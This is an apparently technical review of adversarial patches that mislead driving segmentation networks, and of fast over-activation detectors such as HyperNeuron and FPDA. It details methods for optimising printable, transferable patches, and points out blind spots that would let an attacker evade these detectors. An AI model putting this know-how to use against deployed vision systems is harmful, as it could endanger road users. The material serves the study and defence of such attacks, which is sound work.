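# Fast detection of adversarial patches in semantic segmentation networks, and its trade-off against false alarms

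## Adversarial patches and how they mislead segmentation networks

Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel of an image to a class such as road, car or pedestrian. Driver-assistance and self-driving systems use it to find where the drivable surface ends and what is on it. The neural networks that perform it work well on ordinary street scenes, but an attacker can mislead them with an adversarial patch. This is a coloured pattern computed to make a network mislabel the scene around it when it hangs on a billboard in view of the camera. Since 2021 researchers have built detectors that flag a patch while the network is running, chiefly by looking for abnormally large values among the network's internal outputs. These detectors have to keep up with a camera without flagging the harmless images that make up almost all driving.

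### Segmentation networks for driving

An image enters the network as a grid of pixels. For each pixel $i$ of the image $x$ and each class $j$, the network $f$ returns a probability $f_i^j(x)$, and the pixel's label is the class with the highest probability:

$$SS_i(x) = \arg\max_j f_i^j(x)$$

Most experiments in this field use Cityscapes, a public collection of street photographs with 19 classes. It has 2,975 images for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing, each 1024 × 2048 pixels, so a network labels about two million pixels per image.

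Segmentation networks are usually scored by mean intersection over union, or mIoU. Suppose 100 pixels show a pedestrian, the network marks 80 pixels as pedestrian, and 60 of those are right. The overlap is 60 pixels and the union of the two regions is 120, so the intersection over union for that class is 0.5. The mIoU is the average over all classes, and a perfect score is 1. Thin classes such as poles carry the same weight in the average as the road, so one cannot tell from a fall in mIoU alone how much of the image the network mislabeled.

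The most accurate segmentation networks are often too slow for large images in a moving car. *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models* (Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues, 2022) therefore tests ICNet, BiSeNet and DDRNet, three lighter networks that split the work between parallel branches. A network needs context from a wide part of the picture to decide whether a grey area is road or pavement, and it can get this with little computation from a shrunken copy. It also needs fine detail, which shrinking destroys, to place the kerb within a few pixels. Running one deep stack of layers at full resolution would supply both, but slowly. A real-time network instead extracts context in one branch and detail in another, then merges the two. ICNet merges its branches in dedicated fusion units, BiSeNet adds attention modules that weight the features, and DDRNet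 passes information between its two branches at several points. On undisturbed Cityscapes images they reach an mIoU of 0.78, 0.69 and 0.78 respectively. Rossolini and colleagues placed their detector at the first layer that joins all the branches, because a patch might do its damage through any one of them.

### How an attacker makes a patch

The first attacks on segmentation slightly changed every pixel of the image. This requires control over the digital image inside the car, and an attacker with that control has more effective ways to interfere. A patch completely replaces a small region and leaves the rest of the image unchanged, so it can be a physical object.

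Making one resembles training a network, except that the network's weights stay fixed and the pixels of the patch change. The attacker starts from random colours, pastes them into a street image, runs the network and computes a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. The gradient of the loss shows how to alter each patch pixel so as to raise it further. The attacker takes a small step in that direction, clips the colours to the valid range and repeats. In symbols, the attacker looks for the patch

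$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,\zeta,\,\eta}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(f(\tilde{x}),\, y\big)\right]$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the image $x$ with the patch in it, $y$ holds the correct labels, $\zeta$ is a random change to the patch's appearance and $\eta$ is a random placement.

Averaging over many images $x$ gives a universal patch, which also works on scenes the attacker did not have. Rossolini and colleagues optimised theirs on 250 training images and measured its effect on all 500 validation images. Averaging over $\zeta$ and $\eta$, known as expectation over transformation, makes the patch robust to changes in viewing conditions. *AdvScene* (2026), a study of how patches perform across changing views of one scene, lists the usual transformations as rotation, scaling, shifts, and changes of perspective and brightness. A pattern that works only at one exact size and position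 scores badly on average, so the optimisation moves towards patterns that still work from another distance or in other light. On Cityscapes, Rossolini and colleagues varied the patch's size between 80% and 120%, shifted it by up to half its own width and height, and added random noise. For tests in a simulator, they also varied brightness and contrast by 10%. Two further penalties in the loss discourage fine pixel-to-pixel texture, which a camera blurs away, and colours that a printer cannot produce.

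Printing severely limits the colours a physical adversarial patch can use. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) reports that when a chart of 216 colours was printed and scanned, its average colour saturation fell from 60.1 to 32.7 on a standard scale.

Adversarial patches made with random transformations are less effective in digital tests but can be more effective in a simulated street. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues made patches with and without these transformations. On Cityscapes, the largest patch made without them reduced DDRNet's mIoU to 0.09, while the one made with them left it at 0.45. In a simulated street, the order reversed. At one of the three sites, DDRNet scored 0.62 with a random patch, 0.62 with the patch made without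 transformations and 0.52 with the patch made with them. Digital tests of patches made without transformations are therefore a poor guide to how well a poster could mislead the network.

The choice of loss also matters. An ordinary loss adds up the error over all pixels, including those the network already misclassifies because of the patch, and these can outweigh the rest. Rossolini and colleagues left out the pixels under the patch, separated the remaining ones into still correct and already wrong, and weighted the still-correct group by its share of the image. The optimisation first makes more pixels wrong and only later increases the error on those already wrong. When Nesti and colleagues tested this loss on ICNet, it converged after about 25 passes through the training images, while the ordinary loss was still converging slowly at 200.

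### Damage on Cityscapes

Rossolini and colleagues compared each optimised patch with a patch of random colours of the same size, which separates the effect of the pattern from the effect of placing any object in the scene. They computed mIoU only over the pixels outside the patch, so that the covered pixels would not count as damage. The table gives mIoU with the random patch, then with the optimised one.

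| Network | One patch, 150×300 | One patch, 200×400 | One patch, 300×600 | Two patches, 212×424 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 0.76 → 0.62 | 0.75 → 0.55 | 0.75 → 0.43 | 0.68 → 0.21 |
| BiSeNet | 0.67 → 0.48 | 0.67 → 0.32 | 0.65 → 0.22 | 0.60 → 0.20 |
| DDRNet | 0.77 → 0.70 | 0.77 → 0.63 | 0.76 → 0.53 | 0.72 → 0.35 |

Random patches do little harm, but the optimised 300×600 patch cuts BiSeNet's score by two thirds and DDRNet's by well under a third. Splitting the same area into two patches lowers ICNet's and DDRNet's scores more at every size tested, probably because the damage then starts from two places. BiSeNet is an exception at the smaller sizes, where a single patch does more damage.

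The 300×600 patch in these results fills 8.6% of the frame and sits near its centre. A real billboard would fill that much only at close range. The earlier paper by Nesti and colleagues reports lower scores for the same networks and patch sizes (0.60 → 0.38 for ICNet at 300×600, for example). Its scores with random patches fall steeply as the patch grows, as they would if the average included the pixels under the patch, so the two sets of scores should not be compared with each other.

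Degrading the output in general is easier than producing a chosen error. When Rossolini and colleagues used a universal patch to relabel road as sidewalk, the score for the road class fell from 0.98 to 0.12 on DDRNet and to 0.37 on BiSeNet, but only to 0.94 on ICNet. Universal patches meant to make pedestrians vanish hardly worked. The pedestrian score went from 0.89 to 0.88 on DDRNet, from 0.76 to 0.73 on ICNet and from 0.85 to 0.70 on BiSeNet. Patches made for a single image did better, lowering DDRNet's pedestrian score from 0.65 to 0.26 on average, but an attacker who puts a patch on a billboard cannot know which image the camera will capture.

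*On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Kontár and Horváth, 2022) offers a reason why it is hard for an attacker to choose which errors a patch causes. On one Cityscapes image, a patch of only 2×2 pixels changed the class of 7,461 pixels in DeepLab V3, a widely used segmentation network. A network made of common layers divides its input space into a finite number of regions in which it behaves linearly, and the paper puts that number at no more than $10^{584}$ for a 2×2 patch on DeepLab V3. If each pixel's winning class stays fixed within a region, as the proof assumes, the patch can produce at most that many output maps. A rectangle of $W \times H$ pixels with $D$ classes has $D^{WH}$ possible labellings, so with 19 classes, $10^{584}$ maps could cover every labelling of a square of at most about 21×21 pixels. The patch therefore cannot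 impose an arbitrary labelling on the thousands of pixels it disturbs. The proof's assumption is not strictly true, since a purely linear classifier has one region and several classes, so the sizes are best taken as rough magnitudes.

### Weaker effects in simulated streets

Pasting a patch into a photograph does not account for the billboard's angle, distance and lighting. Rossolini and colleagues therefore moved to CARLA, an open driving simulator. They put billboards at three places in a virtual town, retrained the networks on images from the simulator, and rendered each patch as part of the scene at a size of 3.75 by 7.5 metres. They also gave the attacker the exact position of the camera and billboard in every training image, so that the optimisation could warp the patch as the camera would capture it.

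Even so, a single patch had little effect. Compared with a random patch, the best-informed attack lowered mIoU by 0.02 to 0.13 across the nine combinations of network and place. BiSeNet lost the most at the first site (0.44 to 0.31) and almost nothing at the other two. Adding a second billboard of the same size caused larger losses in some places, such as 0.39 to 0.23 for BiSeNet at the first site. The simulator scores include the billboard's own pixels and start from a lower baseline, so they are not directly comparable with the Cityscapes figures. The attacks still clearly lowered mIoU, and a street trial with a printed poster suggested an effect in the same direction.

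In these more realistic settings, the wrong labels mostly appear near the patch, and distant parts of the image keep their correct classes. One cause is the network's architecture. ICNet, BiSeNet and DDRNet are built mainly from convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels, so the influence of a small region fades with distance. In a transformer, every part of the image can directly influence every other part. Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025) found in *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* that patches against convolutional networks corrupted the labels around them, while a patch against the transformer SegFormer caused sky and trees at the far edge of the image to be labelled as buildings.

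The damage a patch causes depends on how it was optimised as well as on the network's architecture. In aerial experiments, Shrestha and colleagues tried to hide vehicles from a version of SegFormer with a two-metre decal on the roof. A decal optimised for a single frame, with no limits on colour, erased 47.0% of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal. When one decal had to work for all vehicles, altitudes and placements, the figure dropped to 6.5%, and with printable colours to 3.0%. Requiring the patch to be universal therefore confined the damage, even in a transformer. Shekhar and colleagues also used universal patches and still saw damage far away, but they always placed the patch in the centre of the image, which makes the attack much easier. Pictures of spectacular failures in this literature therefore mean little unless one knows how many scenes and positions the patch had to work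 in.

### Transfer between networks

All the attacks on ICNet, BiSeNet and DDRNet described so far assume the attacker has a copy of the network. Carmakers do not publish their networks, so much of the threat to their cars depends on whether a patch made for one network also works on another.

Shekhar and colleagues tested this with seven networks: ICNet, two versions of BiSeNet, three sizes of a newer real-time design called PIDNet, and SegFormer. They optimised one 200×200 patch for each network and tried every patch on every network. Each patch lowered the mIoU of its own network, but by very different amounts. ICNet fell only from 0.656 to 0.620, while the second BiSeNet fell from 0.684 to 0.299. No patch lowered another network's mIoU more than 0.0023 below its value with random colours, even among the three PIDNets, which share a design.

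The patches in that result were not designed to transfer between networks. In *OmniPatch*, Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tried to make a patch that would. They optimised it first against SegFormer alone, then against SegFormer and the smallest PIDNet together, with an extra term that favours changes that harm both networks. They also placed the patch where SegFormer's predictions are least certain, which on Cityscapes is around poles. The table gives the mIoU of four networks that were not used in the optimisation.

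| Network | Random patch | Patch made for PIDNet-S alone | OmniPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-M | 0.8618 | 0.8615 | 0.7393 |
| PIDNet-L | 0.8996 | 0.8984 | 0.7530 |
| BiSeNetV1 | 0.7057 | 0.7120 | 0.6410 |
| BiSeNetV2 | 0.6845 | 0.6848 | 0.6036 |

The patch covers 1.9% of the image, so losses of 0.06 to 0.15 on unfamiliar networks are a real advance, though a smaller one than they appear. The figures in the middle column are Shekhar and colleagues' published results for a patch in the centre of the image. Aggarwal and colleagues found that a patch does more harm at their chosen location than in the centre, so part of the gap comes from placement. PIDNet-M and PIDNet-L are larger relatives of a network used in the optimisation, so the two BiSeNets are better evidence of transfer between designs. The tests were digital only and did not include ICNet or DDRNet.

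How well a patch transfers also depends heavily on the target network. Shrestha and colleagues optimised their printable decal against a small SegFormer and one object detector. In simulation, the decal made DeepLabv3 miss 77% of the vehicles it had previously found, compared with 17% for an ordinary decal of the same size. A network with a different transformer missed 4%. When they photographed printed decals on model cars, they recorded no successful attack, but the trial was too small to rule out success rates up to 13.3%, a range that includes the 12.1% predicted by their simulation. Keeping a network secret therefore gives some protection against patches, but the 2026 results make it unwise to rely on secrecy.

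### Detecting, masking and certifying

Detecting a patch means deciding whether an image contains one. This raises an alarm but does not correct the segmentation. Masking means estimating where the patch is, covering that area and running the network at least once more to try to recover the correct labels. Certified detection comes with a proof that no patch up to a stated size can change the checked output without setting off the alarm, however much the attacker knows about the defence. Ordinary detectors have no such proof, and their reported success applies only to the attacks tested.

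One can also train a network to resist patches, which lowers the damage but gives no warning when an attack succeeds. Rossolini and colleagues surveyed the defences available at the time and found that most patch detection methods slowed the network too much for driving, and that only some of those designed for image classifiers or object detectors could be adapted to segmentation. A detector that uses values the network has already computed avoids most of that delay.

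### Counting the errors

A detector of this kind gives each image a score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a fixed limit, the alarm threshold. It can fail by missing a patch or by flagging a clean image, one without a patch. Take an invented test with 1,000 patched and 1,000 clean images:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 patched images | 940 | 60 |
| 1,000 clean images | 20 | 980 |

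The detection rate, often called the true positive rate, is the share of patched images that set off the alarm, here 94% (940 of 1,000). The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of clean images that set it off, here 2% (20 of 1,000). The two rates have separate denominators, so neither depends on how many patched images the test contains. Unless stated otherwise, both refer to single frames.

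Lowering the alarm threshold catches more patches but also flags more clean images. In the invented test, it might give 980 correct alarms and 70 false ones, a detection rate of 98% and a false alarm rate of 7%. Plotting the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold produces the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, and the area under it is the AUC. An AUC of 1 means some threshold separates the two groups without error, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen patched image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Because the AUC summarizes all thresholds, including many that no carmaker would use, two detectors with the same AUC can differ widely in how many patches they catch at a given false alarm rate, such as one in a thousand.

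## Why an effective patch produces unusually large activations

At each position in a grid over the image, a layer of a segmentation network outputs several numbers called activations, one per channel. The activations at one position form its feature vector. Over-activation means an activation far above the range that clean images produce. Damaging patches tend to cause it, and the usual explanation is that a small patch needs a strong internal signal to change the labels of a large scene. *PatchGuard* (2020), a defence for image classifiers, relied on a version of this idea. If each internal feature depends on only a small part of the image, a patch can alter only a few features and must make them abnormally large to change the result.

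In *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021) explained mathematically why an effective patch produces unusually large activations in image classifiers. Rossolini (2025) adapted the argument to segmentation in *Towards Trustworthy AI*.

### The change needed to relabel one pixel

The derivation concerns the last layer of the backbone, the part of the network that extracts features before a final layer turns them into class scores. Let $h$ be the feature vector of one pixel in the clean image. The final layer has a weight vector for each class, and the class's score is the dot product of that vector with $h$, which equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. A class therefore scores highly when $h$ is long and points in the same direction as the class's weight vector.

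A patch changes the vector from $h$ to $h + d$. Let $w_r$ be the weight vector of the right class, $w_a$ that of the wrong class the attacker wants, and $v = w_a - w_r$ their difference. The wrong class beats the right one when $v \cdot (h + d) > 0$. Dividing by the length of $v$ gives

$$\|d\|\cos(d, v) > \alpha\,\|h\|, \qquad \alpha = -\cos(h, v)$$

The network labels the clean pixel correctly, so $\alpha$ is positive, and Rossolini assumes it is close to 1 in a well-trained network. A cosine is at most 1, so the change must be longer than $\alpha\|h\|$.

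A universal patch has to work on scenes whose clean vectors $h$ point in many directions. A change $d$ tailored to cancel one of these vectors would fail on others, but a change along the wrong class's weights $w_a$ raises that class's score in every scene. Rossolini therefore assumes that $d$ lines up with both $w_a$ and $v$ on average. A confident error then requires $d$ to be much longer than $\alpha\|h\|$, and he concludes that the attacked vector $h + d$ must be over-activated too.

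### Gaps between a large change and a large activation

That conclusion does not hold for every error. Suppose $h$ has length 1 and points directly away from $v$, while $d$ has length 1.1 and points along $v$. The wrong class wins, but the attacked vector has length only 0.1. For the wrong class to lead by as much as the right class did before, $d$ must have length 2, which makes the attacked vector exactly as long as the clean one. Here, the vector grows only if the wrong class leads by more than the right class did.

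The result also depends on the angle between the two classes' weights. Yu and colleagues treat them as perpendicular, which they say is approximately true of common networks. The change Rossolini assumes, which lines up with both $w_a$ and $v$, is then impossible, because these two directions are 45 degrees apart if the weight vectors are equally long. The table shows the results for perpendicular weights of equal length and a clean vector of length 1 along the right class's weights.

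| Direction of the change | Length of change at a tie | Length of attacked vector at a tie | Length of change for an equally confident error | Length of attacked vector for that error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along $v$ | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| Along $w_a$ | 1.00 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 2.24 |

If universal patches push along $w_a$, even a misclassification by a small margin lengthens the vector. A patch that also suppresses the correct class by pushing along $v$ needs a smaller change and may not lengthen the vector.

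It is harder to keep the vector short with a universal patch. An attacker with a single image can cancel $h$ and stop just past the tie, but a universal patch has to relabel pixels with long clean vectors as well as short ones. Suppose three pixels have clean vectors of length 0.5, 1 and 2, all pointing directly away from $v$. Adding a vector of length 2.1 in the direction of $v$ relabels all three and leaves vectors of length 1.6, 1.1 and 0.1. The first is now more than three times as long as it was in the clean image. But it is shorter than the longest clean vector, and a detector can compare it only with the range of clean values.

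In practice, patches often push the wrong class's score well above the correct class's score, because the usual loss keeps growing as the network becomes more confident in the error. An attacker who knows about the detector can counteract this by penalizing large activations.

Three other simplifications limit the derivation:

- It assumes one target class. Many of the patches tested on driving networks aim only to make the output worse, so different pixels can move to different wrong classes and there is no common $w_a$.
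- It deals with the length of a vector, while a detector may look for large individual activations. A vector of length 16 with 256 channels could have the value 1 in every channel or 16 in a single one.
- It applies to the layer just before the class scores. If a detector reads an earlier layer, the nonlinear steps in between break the direct link between a feature vector and a class score.

### Influence fades with distance

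The algebra describes the pixel whose label changes. That pixel may be far from the patch, and in a convolutional network the patch's influence fades with distance. To estimate how fast, Rossolini et al. and Yu et al. both use a result from Luo et al. on the effective receptive field, the area of the image that noticeably influences one output. Luo et al. measured an input pixel's influence by how much the output changes, on average, when that pixel changes slightly. Under strong assumptions, this influence falls off with distance like a Gaussian. The width of the Gaussian grows with the square root of the number of layers, so a network four times as deep has an effective receptive field only twice as wide.

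With a Gaussian of standard deviation $s$, the influence at distance $r$ is $e^{-r^2/2s^2}$ of its value at the centre. It falls to 61% at a distance of $s$, 14% at $2s$ and 1.1% at $3s$, so the signal at the patch would have to be 1.6, 7.4 and 90 times as strong, respectively, to cause the same change. In the example above, a change of 1.1 was enough for a narrow error. Causing that error at a distance of $2s$ would require a signal of about 8 at the patch.

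This makes the case for over-activation much stronger, because the positions at the patch need large values to affect the mislabeled pixel, even if that pixel ends up with a short vector. The multiples are rough, since they assume that doubling the signal at the patch doubles its effect everywhere, but they fit the mostly local damage that patches cause in convolutional networks.

### Measurements in image classifiers

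Yu and colleagues studied classifiers that average the feature vectors of all positions before computing the class scores, a step called global average pooling. When the weights are perpendicular and the change is as efficient as possible, a patch succeeds only if the average length of the changes exceeds 0.71 times the average length of the clean vectors. The influence of a patch is concentrated around it, so the change there has to be much larger than the average, whereas a change spread evenly over the image would not stand out anywhere.

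For ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and a patch covering 5% of the image, Yu and colleagues estimated that the largest change must be at least 2.2 times the average clean length. This held for 99.2% of the images they tested. The figure is not a strict minimum, because it assumes that clean vectors line up perfectly with their class. When they are less aligned, a smaller change is enough for the patch to succeed. Yu and colleagues also compared the longest feature vector in each image and found a clear gap between clean and patched images. This showed that the attacked vectors themselves were long, which does not follow from the algebra alone.

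The effect grows through the network. At the ends of ResNet-50's four main stages, Yu and colleagues found that the average change at the centre of the patch was 1.05, 1.80, 2.98 and 3.39 times the average clean length. They used an average here because early layers are too uneven for a single maximum. Rossolini likewise found that summing all channels in an early layer and applying a threshold did not reveal a patch. A detector based on large activations should therefore work better on a late layer.

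Yu and colleagues also tested whether the patch needs these long vectors to succeed. They added steps to ResNet-50 that shorten any feature vector longer than the average in its layer, then optimised new patches against the modified network. The network's accuracy rose from 0.3% to 58.3% on patched images and fell from 76.1% to 72.4% on clean ones. Limiting the long vectors removed much of the attack's effect even though the attacker could adapt, which is better evidence than a correlation.

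When Yu and colleagues optimised a patch for a single image instead, the modified network still classified 50.6% of the attacked images correctly. Their derivation assumes a universal patch, so they leave the reason open. The inequality for $d$ partly explains the result. A change that is poorly aligned with $v$ must be longer to have the same effect, so the minimum length does not depend on whether the patch is universal.

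Universal attacks can raise activations even when they are not confined to a patch. Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021) added faint patterns to whole images in *Real-time Detection of Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations* and tried to detect them from activations in ResNet-50. One pattern caused errors on 83.5% of images and was detectable with an AUC of 0.95. Patterns harder to detect generally fooled the network much less often, but the relation is loose. Among five patterns that each aimed at a particular class, the most successful reached its target on 86.3% of images and had the lowest AUC, 0.940, while the least successful reached its target on 70.6% and had an AUC of 0.970.

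### Global pooling as a shortcut

When a network averages over the whole image, one very long vector can influence the result from any position. Segmentation networks keep positions separate for most of their computation, but some contain a similar step. For example, BiSeNet's attention modules average each channel over the whole grid and use the result to strengthen or weaken that channel everywhere. A patch that shifts this average can therefore affect distant pixels without the Gaussian decay.

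The signal still has to be strong, because the rest of the image dilutes it. A 300×600 patch covers 8.6% of a Cityscapes frame. If it affects only the positions it covers, it must raise their activations by about 12 times the channel's average to double that average. A 200×200 patch covers 1.9% of the frame, so it must raise them by about 52 times the average.

Pooling might help explain why a single large patch reduced mIoU more in BiSeNet than in ICNet or DDRNet, but the three networks differ in many other ways. Shekhar and colleagues saw local damage in the first version of BiSeNet too, so the shortcut had no obvious effect with their 200×200 patch. Patches can have distant effects in other segmentation networks. Kontár and Horváth describe an earlier attack in which a patch elsewhere in the scene created "dead zones" for a particular class of objects.

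### Transformers

A transformer divides the image into small squares and represents each one by a vector called a token. Its attention layers mix the tokens using weights that depend on their content. If the network ends in a linear layer that computes class scores, the algebra for $h$ and $d$ still applies to that layer, but the argument from distance fails because attention links distant tokens directly. Many transformers also rescale every token to a standard size before each attention layer, so a long vector does not automatically have more influence. A patch might therefore damage distant predictions because its tokens receive large attention weights, without producing extreme activations.

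Rossolini lists over-activation in transformers as a question for future work. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a test of it in a transformer-based segmentation network. Shekhar and colleagues used a patch to lower the mIoU of SegFormer, one such network, from 0.812 to 0.449, but they examined only the predicted labels.

Rossolini used ten simulated scenes to test an over-activation detector on GLPDepth, a network that estimates distances from an image using a transformer encoder. The patches increased the depth error in all ten scenes, but the detector's AUC ranged from 0.00 to 0.51. It did no better than chance, and in some scenes it consistently scored patched images lower than clean ones. This is weak evidence about transformers in general, because the detector used the layer that first turns the image into tokens, before any attention takes place. Over-activation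 might still appear in later layers.

Patches leave other traces in transformers that classify images. *STRAP-ViT* (2026) finds the tokens affected by a patch using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and then scrambles those tokens. With this defence, accuracy under attack stayed within 2 to 3% of the clean level on two pretrained transformers. Because the divergence compares distributions, a token can stand out even if none of its activations is unusually large.

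## The Fast Patch Detection Algorithm, step by step

The Fast Patch Detection Algorithm (FPDA) adds up the unusually large activations in one layer of a segmentation network and raises an alarm if the sum is too high. Rossolini and colleagues developed it from HyperNeuron, a detector that Co and colleagues designed for image classifiers. Both compare a layer's activations with those from clean images, but they summarize the layer differently, which affects how fast they run and which patches they can catch.

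### HyperNeuron

For each channel $c$ of a layer, HyperNeuron reduces the map of activations to a single number $A_c$, which is either their average or their standard deviation. The defender first runs clean images through the network and records the mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ of that number for each channel. For a new image $x$, HyperNeuron then computes

$$Z_c(x) = \frac{A_c(x) - \mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

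If a channel's average is usually 0.40 on clean images, with a standard deviation of 0.05, then a rise to 0.65 gives a $Z_c$ of 5. HyperNeuron averages the highest few per cent of the channels' $Z_c$ values and flags the image if the result exceeds a fixed limit. To set the limit, the defender picks a tolerable false alarm rate, such as 5%, and finds the value that 5% of clean images exceed.

Co and colleagues tested HyperNeuron on ResNet-50 against faint patterns spread over the whole image and against circular patches. They took the baseline from 50,000 training images and measured detection on 50,000 others. The average of each channel in block 3.0, the eighth of the network's 16 blocks, worked best against faint patterns, and the standard deviation in the last block worked best against patches. They set each detector to a false alarm rate of 5% and also ran the two detectors together.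 In the table, an attack succeeds if the classifier gets the image wrong and no alarm goes off.

| | No detector | Average, block 3.0 | Standard deviation, last block | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint patterns that succeed | 80.3% | 14.4% | 78.9% | 13.5% |
| Patches that succeed | 88.7% | 86.6% | 11.4% | 11.1% |
| Clean images classified correctly, with no alarm | 76.1% | 73.6% | 74.2% | 72.9% |
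| Added time per image | – | 0.54 ms | 0.51 ms | 0.86 ms |

Each setting is almost useless against the other attack. A calculation helps explain why the two statistics behave so differently. Suppose the activations in one channel of a clean image have a standard deviation of 1. A patch that raises 16% of the positions by 3 increases the channel's average by 0.48, and a faint pattern that raises every position by 0.5 increases it by about the same amount. But the patch also increases the standard deviation to about 1.5, while the faint pattern leaves it at 1.

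The AUC was above 0.9 for patches that covered at least 8% of the image, and at least 0.8 for patches that covered 4%. These figures are probably slightly optimistic, because Co and colleagues chose the last block after comparing all 16 on patches of the same kind. They are also weak evidence about distant billboards, since a 150×300 patch covers only 2.1% of a Cityscapes frame.

HyperNeuron also worked well on object detectors, which draw boxes around objects instead of labelling every pixel. Co and colleagues tested it on a network that finds advertisements in screenshots of web pages. The attacker tiled a faint pattern across the page, either to hide the advertisements or to make the network report many that were not there. At several layers, HyperNeuron detected both attacks with an AUC above 0.99.

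Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022) later tested FPDA and HyperNeuron on more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches from the APRICOT collection, in *Defending From Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks Through Internal Over-Activation Analysis*. HyperNeuron reached an AUC of 0.975 on one object detector and 0.980 on another, slightly ahead of FPDA's 0.960 and 0.953. The clean photographs came from a different collection, COCO, so some of the separation between patched and clean photographs may reflect differences between the two collections.

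### Why HyperNeuron is slow on segmentation networks

Running both detectors added 0.86 milliseconds per image, a 73% increase over the 1.18 milliseconds ResNet-50 took alone. The patch detector by itself added 43%. Co and colleagues describe the 0.86 milliseconds as a very small delay, and it is small compared with the two seconds they report for SentiNet, an earlier patch detector. They processed images in batches of 64, whereas a car has to handle each frame as it arrives.

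Segmentation makes the problem worse because the maps are much larger. The last block of ResNet-50 outputs about 100,000 activations for a standard 224×224 image. A segmentation layer with 256 channels on a 128×256 grid outputs 8.4 million activations. In tests by Rossolini and colleagues on three driving networks, HyperNeuron increased inference time (the time to process one image) by between 20% (ICNet) and 50% (BiSeNet).

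The FPDA paper gives two reasons why FPDA is faster than HyperNeuron. FPDA shrinks the layer's output first, and it compares activations with a threshold computed in advance, whereas HyperNeuron has to find the highest values anew in every image. These reasons are puzzling for the version of HyperNeuron that Co and colleagues published, because it already shrinks each channel to one number, and ranking the resulting 256 numbers takes almost no time.

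Rossolini and colleagues probably timed a version of HyperNeuron that ranks all the individual activations in the layer. They used the 99.9th percentile for both detectors, which means keeping the top 0.1% of values, and with 256 channels that is less than one value. Their later paper also describes HyperNeuron as working neuron by neuron. If they did time that version, the original HyperNeuron may be faster on a segmentation network than the 20% to 50% suggests.

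### From activations to an alarm

Let $v_{c,i,j}(x)$ be the activation of channel $c$ at row $i$ and column $j$ of the chosen layer. FPDA first keeps only the largest absolute activation at each position:

$$C_{i,j}(x) = \max_c |v_{c,i,j}(x)|$$

The algorithm takes the maximum absolute value across channels at each grid position, which combines the maps of all the channels into one. With 256 channels on a 128×256 grid, this reduces 8.4 million values to 32,768. Taking the maximum preserves an extreme activation that averaging over 256 channels would mostly hide. The algorithm uses absolute values because some layers output negative numbers, and a patch could push an activation far below zero.

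Next, FPDA subtracts the mean $\mu$ of these values on clean images and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\hat{C}_{i,j}(x) = \frac{C_{i,j}(x) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

It then discards every value that does not exceed the selection threshold $\theta$ and adds up the rest. The sum is the over-activation score:

$$s(x) = \sum_{(i,j)\,:\,\hat{C}_{i,j}(x) > \theta} \hat{C}_{i,j}(x)$$

If $s(x)$ exceeds the alarm threshold $\rho$, FPDA flags the whole image. The table shows these steps for an invented layer with four positions and three channels, using $\mu = 1.5$, $\sigma = 0.7$ and $\theta = 4$.

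| Position | Activations | Largest absolute value | Normalized value | Added to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, −1.1, 0.7 | 1.1 | −0.6 | 0 |
| B | 6.4, 0.3, −0.5 | 6.4 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| C | 4.0, 0.9, 1.2 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0 |
| D | 0.1, −7.9, 2.2 | 7.9 | 9.1 | 9.1 |

The score is 16.1, so an alarm threshold of 12 would flag this image. Position C contributes nothing, although its value is well above the mean. Without the selection threshold, thousands of ordinary positions would add their small variations to the score and could obscure a patch's effect on it.

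FPDA gains speed by taking the maximum across channels before it normalizes, but it can then miss large changes in channels whose values are usually small. Suppose one channel is usually around 5 and another is usually around 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If a patch raises the second channel to 2, that activation is 38 standard deviations above its mean, but the maximum at that position is still 5, so FPDA misses the change. A method that compares each channel with its own clean range could catch it.

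This blind spot may matter in practice. Rossolini, Biondi and Buttazzo (2023) found in *Attention-Based Real-Time Defenses for Physical Adversarial Attacks in Vision Applications* that patches act mainly through particular channels in the early layers of BiSeNet and DDRNet. Giving those channels more weight made the patch stand out much more clearly. The blind spot may also partly explain why HyperNeuron beat FPDA on the printed patches, although the two methods differ in other ways.

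The sum also discards the location of the large activations. A hundred over-activated positions scattered over trees and windows can give the same score as a hundred packed into one rectangle, even though only the rectangle looks like a billboard. In their 2022 paper on printed patches, Rossolini and colleagues describe the lack of spatial analysis as a limitation of both HyperNeuron and FPDA. They add that relying on a single layer may allow attacks designed to evade the detector.

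### Calibration

FPDA needs four parameters: $\mu$, $\sigma$, $\theta$ and $\rho$. Rossolini and colleagues took the first three from 1,000 clean images in the Cityscapes training set. They computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the maxima and used them to normalize the same images. They then set the selection threshold $\theta$ to the 99.9th percentile of the normalized values, so one position in a thousand in these images exceeds it.

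To set the alarm threshold, they used another 1,000 clean training images and patched versions of them. They scored every image and chose $\rho$ from the ROC curve. The threshold therefore depends on the patches in this calibration set, and it will be too high if they cause stronger activations than the patches a car later meets. HyperNeuron avoids this problem because its limit comes only from clean images, although Co and colleagues did use attacked images to choose the layer and the statistic.

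Printed patches produce weaker activations than digital ones. When Rossolini and colleagues printed a patch as a poster, they therefore lowered the threshold until 1% of the clean calibration images triggered a false alarm.

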